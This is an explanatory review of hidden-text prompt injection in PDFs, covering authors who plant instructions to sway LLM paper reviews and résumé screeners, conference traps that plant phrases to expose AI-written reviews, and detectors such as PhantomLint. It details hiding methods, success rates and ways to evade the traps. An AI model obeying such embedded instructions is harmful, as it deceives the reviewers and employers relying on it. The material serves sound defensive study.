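A model receives the reviewer's request and the text of the paper together, and it can't reliably distinguish the reviewer's instructions from any in the paper. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tests how this affects ratings. Ten models each reviewed the same 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, once unchanged, once with a short text placed before the paper that contained praise for it and a request for high scores, and once with a text that contained condemnation and a request for low scores. The table shows the share of papers rated "borderline accept" or better.

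| Model | Condemnation | No planted text | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 98% | 99% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 42% | 89% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 17% | 12% | 14% |

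Human reviewers had given such ratings 43% of the time. Most of the models were so lenient that praise could hardly raise their ratings. The condemnation shows the planted text's influence more clearly, since five models went from accepting most of the papers to accepting none.

DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen barely reacted to the planted text, but between 56% and 70% of their ratings were invalid, such as a 4, which the review form doesn't offer. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are also easier to manipulate. If so, a model chosen because it ignores planted text may also be worse at following the reviewer's instructions.

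Keuper added the text after extraction, so the results in the table apply only if hidden text reaches the model. In a separate test, white and tiny text got through ChatGPT and a common PDF library but not Gemini's web chat, which appears to read page images. Liu and Ming's results for shorter PDFs also suggest this.

Other tests found smaller effects. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden request for a positive review raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of one of the instructions found in the preprints, using GPT-4o and two papers that ICLR had rejected. The model listed weaknesses even though the instruction told it not to. Without any hidden text, it had already rated the papers 8.3 and 8 on average, so there was little room to raise the ratings. Lin found that hidden text didn't change the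 output when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

More elaborate attacks may work better. Reviewing earlier work in *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment on 100 ICLR submissions in which attackers refined an instruction by testing it on a substitute AI reviewer. The ratings came close to the maximum within a few rounds.

In the most recent large test, Li and colleagues tested 12 models from five companies on 898 papers. They disguised the instruction with an altered font, so that readers saw an ordinary notice at the top of the first page. They report that simple instructions raised a substantial fraction of low-rated papers to 8 or more out of 10, which they treat as high enough for acceptance. They also report that the effect varied sharply between families of models. Ratings differed between models even without an attack. Llama 3.3 70B rated papers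 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 rated them about half a point lower at two of the three conferences. A weak paper reviewed by Llama may therefore get a good rating without hidden text.

### Marking papers to catch AI-written reviews

Conference organisers can use the same weakness to catch reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. Teachers were already hiding requests for an odd word in assignments and looking for that word in the essays. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed a version for conferences that limits the risk of accusing an honest reviewer.

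The organisers first make a long list of phrases that a review could plausibly contain. For each review, they pick one at random and hide text in the paper's PDF telling a language model to include it. If the review contains the phrase, the reviewer probably used a language model. Rao and colleagues tried opening sentences, rare technical terms and invented citations, and citations worked best. When the instruction was hidden in white text, 98.6% of reviews by the models they tested contained the right citation. Over 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model had paraphrased them.

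Lin quotes the 98.6% as a success rate for hidden instructions in general, but it covers only attempts to make a model add a harmless phrase. Changing a model's rating of a paper is a different task, and hidden instructions often failed at it in the other studies.

A large conference needs a very low error rate because it checks so many reviews. Suppose it has 10,000 reviews, uses the study's list of 109,989 citations, and wants at most a 5% chance of accusing even one honest reviewer. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the reviews, allowing each a 0.0005% risk. But an honest review that contained a citation from the list would match the chosen one with probability 1 in 109,989, or about 0.0009%. That is above the permitted risk, so the test could never flag anyone.

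Rao and colleagues use the fact that few reviews contain any phrase from the list. They show that

chance of any false accusation ≤ (phrases from the list found in all the reviews) / (phrases on the list)

Because the organisers ask for the citation at the start of the review, each review adds at most one to the total. Even if 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews began with a citation from the list, the risk would be under 1%, and the conference could flag every match. If the total is too high, the organisers leave some reviews or phrases out of the test. The guarantee doesn't depend on how people write, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the hidden text can't know which phrase the organisers picked.

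### ICML's use of hidden text in 2026

ICML adapted this method for its 2026 conference, where some reviewers had agreed not to use language models and the others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain that they hid a request in each PDF to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the request over 80% of the time.

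The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each case, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't simply reporting the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues later calculated a probability of 0.0001 that there was even one false accusation.

ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person required to review in return for each submission had broken the rule. The rejections also punished co-authors who may not have known about the violation.

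The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI, so the rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The trap catches only people who upload the PDF and paste the answer into the form with little change. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to avoid and that the method was public for almost the whole review period. It still caught 506 people, which suggests that many reviewers made no effort to hide what they were doing.

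### Objections from reviewers

NeurIPS, which bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, followed in 2026 with hidden text to catch AI-written reviews. Several reviewers objected publicly, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on.

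Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word files for reviewing, which made some of the hidden text visible. He thought the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, then reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers have told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who never asks could still reject an honest paper. Software that searches submissions for hidden instructions would also flag honest papers unless organisers run it before adding their own instructions.

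Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same hidden text in all four of her assigned papers and in the organisers' copy of her own. If the requested phrases were also the same in every paper, Rao and colleagues' guarantee wouldn't apply, because it requires a random choice of phrases for each review. The two phrases given in The Transmitter are fairly ordinary ways to begin a sentence in a review. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the method less effective.

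Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and oversaw scientific integrity at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers who were tired of pasted AI reviews. Atito thinks the method may remove some bad reviews but leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

### Stronger traps, and how reviewers can avoid them

Organisers can use hidden text to make the chatbot leave a mark in the review, or to ask it to refuse. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on the websites of five commercial chatbots between January and March 2026, using 120 papers from 12 journals and conferences. It tested two of the chatbots in two versions each, which made seven settings. The table gives the average success rates across the seven settings for four ways of hiding the request.

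| Where the organisers hide the request | Chatbot refused or gave a warning | Chatbot added the chosen phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent text at the end of the last page | 5% | 16% |
| Replacement text attached to a header or footer | 50% | 54% |
| Tiny pieces scattered over each page | 31% | 49% |
| Invisible text beneath ordinary lines | 76% | 84% |

Requests to include phrases worked more often than requests to refuse, probably because adding a phrase doesn't conflict with what the reviewer asked for. Results also varied widely between chatbots. Invisible text beneath ordinary lines got the phrases into every review by one version of Qwen's chatbot, but into only 42% of those by ChatGPT with GPT-5.2. Kimi and Doubao discarded transparent text altogether. These differences may explain why the text on the last page did much worse than ICML's similar method. Ma and colleagues couldn't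 copy that method exactly because ICML hasn't published it.

The main tests asked for two very common expressions, which appeared together in about 45 (0.05%) of 90,034 ICLR reviews. Someone who habitually uses both would be wrongly suspected every time. Longer phrases, averaging 28 characters or more, almost never appeared together by chance. Rao and colleagues' random choice avoids the problem without requiring the organisers to study past reviews.

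Ma and colleagues also tried to defeat their own traps, using one chatbot and 12 papers. When they asked the chatbot to rephrase its reviews, only one or two of the 12 still contained the phrases. Rao and colleagues' invented citations survived paraphrasing much better, perhaps because models tend to keep names and years as facts. Rephrasing didn't help against traps that made the chatbot refuse, since there was no review to rephrase. Approaching the task gradually over several messages defeated every trap Ma and colleagues tested.

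The traps also fail with chatbots such as Gemini that read a PDF as images. Reviewers who know how PDFs work can strip out the hidden text. Each of the three new hiding methods failed completely against one kind of cleaning, so Ma and colleagues recommend combining the methods.

Honest reviewers should notice little, since the altered pages looked identical to the originals in six PDF readers and browsers. The only problem Ma and colleagues found was some interference when copying text. The functions they list don't include reading aloud, though, and a blind reviewer's screen reader might read out the hidden request. Ma and colleagues advise organisers to announce in their guidelines that they use hidden text. ICML's experience suggests that an announcement wouldn't make the method useless.

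These traps depend on chatbots obeying instructions they find inside documents, the same flaw that dishonest authors exploit. Companies are trying to fix it. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the average success rate of the study's hiding methods fell from 57% to 39% for requested phrases and from 39% to 19% for refusals. Ma and colleagues found that the newer model more often flagged the organisers' text as malicious and refused to follow it.

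## Detectors that compare the page with the extracted text

Software extracts a hidden request to an AI reviewer or a hidden list of skills in a résumé, but an image of the page doesn't show it. A detector can find such text by extracting the page's text, rendering the page as an image, reading the image with OCR, and comparing the two texts. It doesn't have to recognise the hiding method, because white letters, transparent letters and letters beneath a picture are all missing from the image.

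On the gardening page, extraction returns 1,100 words and OCR returns 1,000. The 100 words missing from the OCR output are the fifty copies of "solar energy". The comparison can also expose fraud aimed at people. In *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (2026), it found a substituted name that was invisible on screen in a falsified medical certificate.

### PhantomLint, step by step

Murray built the comparison into PhantomLint, a program that searches PDFs and web pages for hidden instructions to language models. It works in five steps.

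1. It splits the document into blocks of text, such as paragraphs, and records where each one sits on the page.
2. It searches each block for suspicious wording. A small encoder compares short, overlapping stretches of the block with ten typical phrases, such as requests for a good review, and flags any stretch with a similar meaning.
3. If a block contains a flagged stretch, the program renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block and reads that image with OCR.
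4. It lists the words that are in the extracted block but missing from the OCR result, and joins neighbouring ones into passages.
5. It reports a hidden instruction wherever a missing passage overlaps a flagged stretch.

The second step alone would raise many false alarms, because a paper about prompt injection may print such instructions openly, as Murray's own paper does. The detector renders only a small area because it could otherwise mistake a visible copy of the phrase elsewhere on the page for the hidden one.

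A detector can only find text that its own extraction returns. One that skipped switched-off layers, as pdftotext does, would pass a file that uses such a layer to mislead ChatGPT. PhantomLint therefore enlarges each PDF page and switches on all its layers before extracting the text. Tesseract, the OCR program it uses, can read nearly white letters on a white page, which no person would notice. PhantomLint blurs areas of low contrast before running OCR so that Tesseract misses such letters and they count as hidden.

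### What PhantomLint found

Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents in three sets. The first set was 26 files made for the test, 16 PDFs and 10 web pages, which hid an instruction by methods such as text in the background colour, tiny text, clipping, and a font that draws every letter as a blank. PhantomLint found the instruction in all 26.

The second set, used to measure false alarms, was the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML in 2025. PhantomLint flagged three, all harmless, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.092%. OCR had misread non-English letters in two of them and a long passage in very small type in the third. Because there were only three cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.02% and 0.27%. Murray had chosen these papers because ICML's organisers reported hidden instructions in some of them, but PhantomLint found none. The text may have been removed before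 the final versions appeared, or PhantomLint may have missed it.

The third set contained 119 real documents with instructions to language models. Murray began with the preprints that Lin had identified, 17 of which were still online, and found the rest through Google. The instruction was hidden in 113 documents and visible in six. PhantomLint found hidden text in all 113, though not always all of it, and flagged none of the six. However, Murray had searched for much the same phrases that PhantomLint looks for, so the result doesn't show how well the program would detect instructions worded differently.

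Most of the hidden instructions were in CVs and were meant to make the model recommend the applicant. One in a thesis was meant to ruin any AI summary of it. One on a web page was for the model to contact an address, so that the page's owner would learn of the visit, and another was to delete all data.

### Checking every block

PhantomLint's second step would miss hidden keywords. The phrase "solar energy" resembles none of the ten phrases on the list, so the program would never render that part of the gardening page. It would also skip most of the hidden text in the résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied, since over 90% of it contained no instruction.

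A detector could skip the phrase search and compare every block, which might take no longer. PhantomLint averaged 68.25 seconds for an ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, and 43.75 seconds for the real documents, many of which were short CVs. Reading a whole paper with OCR took more than 20 seconds in Liu and Ming's test and 56 seconds in the study of reviewer assignment. The machines differed, so these times are only roughly comparable, but PhantomLint probably spends much of its time searching for suspicious phrases.

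Without the phrase search, false alarms would be a bigger problem than running time. If OCR misread 1% of words, about 76 visible words would look hidden in a paper of 7,649 words, the average length in the reviewer-assignment study. The detector would then flag every honest paper. PhantomLint ignores such errors unless they overlap a suspicious phrase.

A detector could instead require several missing words in a row. If OCR errors fell at random, a run of five would start at only one position in ten billion. Real errors cluster in places such as equations and foreign names, so papers without hidden text would still produce some runs. An attacker could also put "solar energy" in fifty separate places on the page, and no run would be longer than two words.

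Counting how often each word appears in the image and in the extracted text would expose that trick. OCR errors affect many different words once or twice each, while fifty hidden copies of "solar" would make that word appear fifty more times in the extracted text than in the image. PhantomLint checks only whether a word is missing from the image, so one visible "solar" in a block would keep it from flagging any hidden copies in the same block.

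### Giving a model both versions

One of the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built gives a model images of every page of a résumé along with the extracted text, and the model lists the passages that appear only in the extracted text. This method doesn't rely on a list of phrases, so it can find hidden skills as well as hidden instructions.

Their other detector, which supplied the main figures for hidden text in résumés, applies rules first. The rules check the text's size and colour, and flag text as probably hidden if fewer than 1.5% of the pixels where it should appear differ from the background. The pixel check compares the page with the file without reading the page. Only about 2% of résumés then go to a language model.

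Both detectors produced valid results for 62,029 résumés. Based on the hand checks that Zhang and colleagues report, the two together found about 724 real cases. The last two rows of the table are calculated from that estimate, on the assumption that every résumé neither detector flagged was harmless.

| | Rules, then a language model | Model compares pages with text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
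| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Share of flags that were real | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Share of the 724 cases found | 94% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.07% |

The full comparison cost 134 times as much and found fewer cases. Of the 85 résumés that it alone flagged, only 41 contained deliberate hidden text. In many of the others, the model had reported plainly visible text as hidden. Requiring both detectors to agree is the safer rule before rejecting anyone, but it would have found only 517 of the 724 cases, or 71%.

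The comparison also failed outright on some files, mostly because it timed out, and mainly on unusually long résumés, such as those over 20 pages. An applicant could exploit this by padding a file, so a system should treat a file that times out as unchecked. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which would shorten each request and let the software stop at the first suspicious difference.

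### Reading the drawing commands

Software can also look for hidden text in a PDF's drawing commands and fonts, without rendering the page. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that searches files for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the page, such as unpainted letters, switched-off layers and replacement text. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper. It flagged all 25 of their tricks, but they had written its rules for those tricks, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect new ones.

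Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a classifier instead and tested it on CrackedPDFs, their collection of 29,322 files. They generated the files from 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and worksheets. They hid instructions in 9,774 of the files, and the other 19,548 were harmless. Some of these were matched controls, which are harmless versions of the documents that carry hidden instructions. Without such controls, a classifier could succeed by recognising traces of how the files were produced.

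The test used 2,919 files made from documents outside the classifier's training data, and 973 of the files contained hidden instructions. The table gives each detector's F1 score, the usual form of the F-measure.

| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, an existing detector that reads only extracted text | 0.390 |
| Simple classifier using only drawing commands | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
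| Stronger classifier using only drawing commands | 0.651 |
| Hybrid classifier using document features and extracted text | 0.960 |

Because a third of the test files were manipulated, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.500. The simple classifier scored barely higher. PromptGuard found only a quarter of the manipulated files, even though they all contained the kind of instruction it looks for. The hybrid classifier found 971 of the 973 manipulated files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (4.0%).

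Thienpreecha and Subramanian then looked for shortcuts, which are accidental features of the test files that give away the answer. A classifier that used only word statistics from the extracted text had scored perfectly. They discounted its score because the classifier had learned to recognise artificial phrases, including a fixed marker that the generator wrapped around each hidden instruction. They removed the markers before training the hybrid.

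They also retrained the hybrid on shuffled labels, and its score fell to 0.500. This suggests it hadn't simply memorised documents that reappeared in the test. The check can't rule out a shortcut such as the marker, though, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the marker and the label.

The matched controls give better evidence. The hybrid scored the manipulated file higher than its harmless counterpart in all 973 pairs, but it classified only 95.9% of these files correctly. That is about 80 errors, the same number as in the whole test, so all 78 false alarms seem to have come from the matched controls. The false positive rate would then be 8% for those controls and zero for the untouched originals. If so, unusual but harmless files may trigger many more false alarms than plain ones.

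The hybrid also did badly on some hiding methods that it hadn't met in training. On acrostics, which spell out a message with chosen letters of other words, it ranked the manipulated file above its counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. With messages hidden in tiny characters, it ranked every pair correctly, but its F1 score was low because its cut-off for flagging a file was no longer suitable.

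All the hidden text in CrackedPDFs consists of instructions, and using the drawing commands alone gave poor results. The hybrid probably relies partly on the wording of those instructions, so it might miss hidden keywords too.

### Ten thousand documents, twenty of them manipulated

Manipulated files are usually much rarer than the one in three in that test, so at the same error rates a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false. If an organisation receives 10,000 documents and 20 contain hidden text meant to mislead its software, the expected number of false alarms is the false positive rate multiplied by the other 9,980. The table applies each study's measured rates to this example.

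| Detector | False positive rate | False alarms | Manipulated files found | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | 0.092% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| Rules, then a language model | 0.18% | 18 | 19 | 51% |
| Model compares pages with text | 0.07% | 7 | 15 | 68% |
| CrackedPDFs hybrid | 4.0% | 400 | 20 | 5% |

The hybrid's F1 score would drop from 0.960 to about 0.09, even though the detector is the same. At five minutes per file, a person would need 35 hours to check the hybrid's 420 flags and less than two and a half hours to check PhantomLint's 29.

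The rates come from different kinds of document, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. In PhantomLint's row, all 20 files are assumed to contain instructions similar to those on its list. If the files contained keywords instead, PhantomLint might detect none of them and still raise its nine false alarms.

The share of manipulated files matters as much as the choice of detector. If 1% of files were manipulated, about the rate Zhang and colleagues found among résumés, 20% of the hybrid's flags would be correct. If 10% were manipulated, the rate ManpowerGroup gave for the résumés it scans with AI, according to Entrepreneur, 73% of the flags would be correct. A buyer should therefore estimate the rate among the organisation's own documents before relying on a vendor's accuracy figure.

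OCR is the slow part of the comparison. According to the *OCR* page in the documentation for PyMuPDF, the PDF library that PhantomLint uses, it is about a thousand times slower than ordinary extraction. At 20 seconds per file, one machine would take 56 hours to read all 10,000 documents.

Liu and Ming's scanner would scan the same files in about 50 minutes and leave only the suspicious ones for OCR. Most of its flags on academic papers were for incomplete font information, but it also flagged 3.1% of the papers for an ambiguous reading order and 0.1% for signs of hidden text. At most 10% of academic papers would need OCR, which would take about five and a half hours. The scanner flagged at most 2.7% of 5,000 PDFs from the web, and at that rate OCR for 10,000 files would take at most about an hour and a half.

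Scanning first reduces the number of files that need OCR, but OCR never checks a manipulated file that the scanner misses. Other quick first checks have the same weakness. A font check detects only altered fonts, stripping hidden text from HTML requires correctly interpreting the page's style rules, and a compression test detects only heavy repetition.

### Hidden text with an honest purpose

Some files need hidden text to work. A scanned page is only a picture, so software makes it searchable by running OCR and adding the words as an invisible layer. PyMuPDF's documentation describes this layer as hidden text in a special font without visible letter shapes. A rule against invisible text would flag every searchable scan.

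Comparing the words avoids this error, because the hidden words match those in the picture. It also closes a loophole that would exist if a detector exempted scans from its rules. An attacker could then scan a harmless page and write different text into the invisible layer, and the detector could find the mismatch only by reading the picture.

However, OCR programs don't always agree. The text layer may come from an old program that read "soil" as "soll", and a detector using a newer program would then flag "soll" as hidden. The detector can allow for this by accepting words that differ by a letter or two from a visible word in the same place. An attacker can't gain much from this allowance, since "solar" and "soil" are about as close in spelling as two words useful to an attacker will get.

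Text for screen readers is harder to handle. A photograph's description isn't visible on the page, so the comparison will report all of it as hidden. PDF replacement text raises the same problem. Flagging all accessibility text would penalise authors who made their documents accessible, but ignoring it all would miss attacks that use replacement text. A detector could allow picture descriptions but check them for instructions or long lists of keywords, and compare replacement text with the visible words it stands for.

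Someone other than the author sometimes adds the hidden text. A detector that caught all hidden text would have flagged every paper that ICML sent to reviewers in 2026, because Agarwal and colleagues had put some in each one.

Missing information is even weaker evidence. The system in *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* rated an unaltered letter as a moderate risk, mainly because the file lacked a block of metadata that many legitimate programs never write.

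### Using the image instead of the extracted text

Software that works only from the page image doesn't need a comparison. Luo and colleagues recommend this approach for uses where security matters.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) tests giving models an image of the text as a defence against prompt injection, and finds that strong models can still do their tasks. Models are most likely to make errors where the exact characters matter, as in product codes or program code, and may give a wrong answer with confidence. Services typically charge about ten times as much for an image as for the text it replaces, but total costs in the tests never more than doubled, because the models also read long fixed instructions as ordinary text.

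A system can avoid most of these errors by using OCR only as a check. If the OCR output matches the extracted text, the system passes on the extracted text, which has the exact characters. If they differ, it holds the file for a person to review. A misread product code then causes a needless review instead of a wrong answer.

Even a perfect comparison of words would miss attacks that change only the order of the text. In one of Liu and Ming's test files, the page shows six items in two columns, and a person reads across the rows. The file stores the left column first, so some programs extract the items in a different order. Every word matches, but a value may follow the wrong label.

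Checking the order as well would catch this, but ordinary tables and multi-column pages can also make reading order ambiguous. Liu and Ming therefore never treat ambiguous order as strong evidence, although it was the most common reason their scanner flagged a web PDF.
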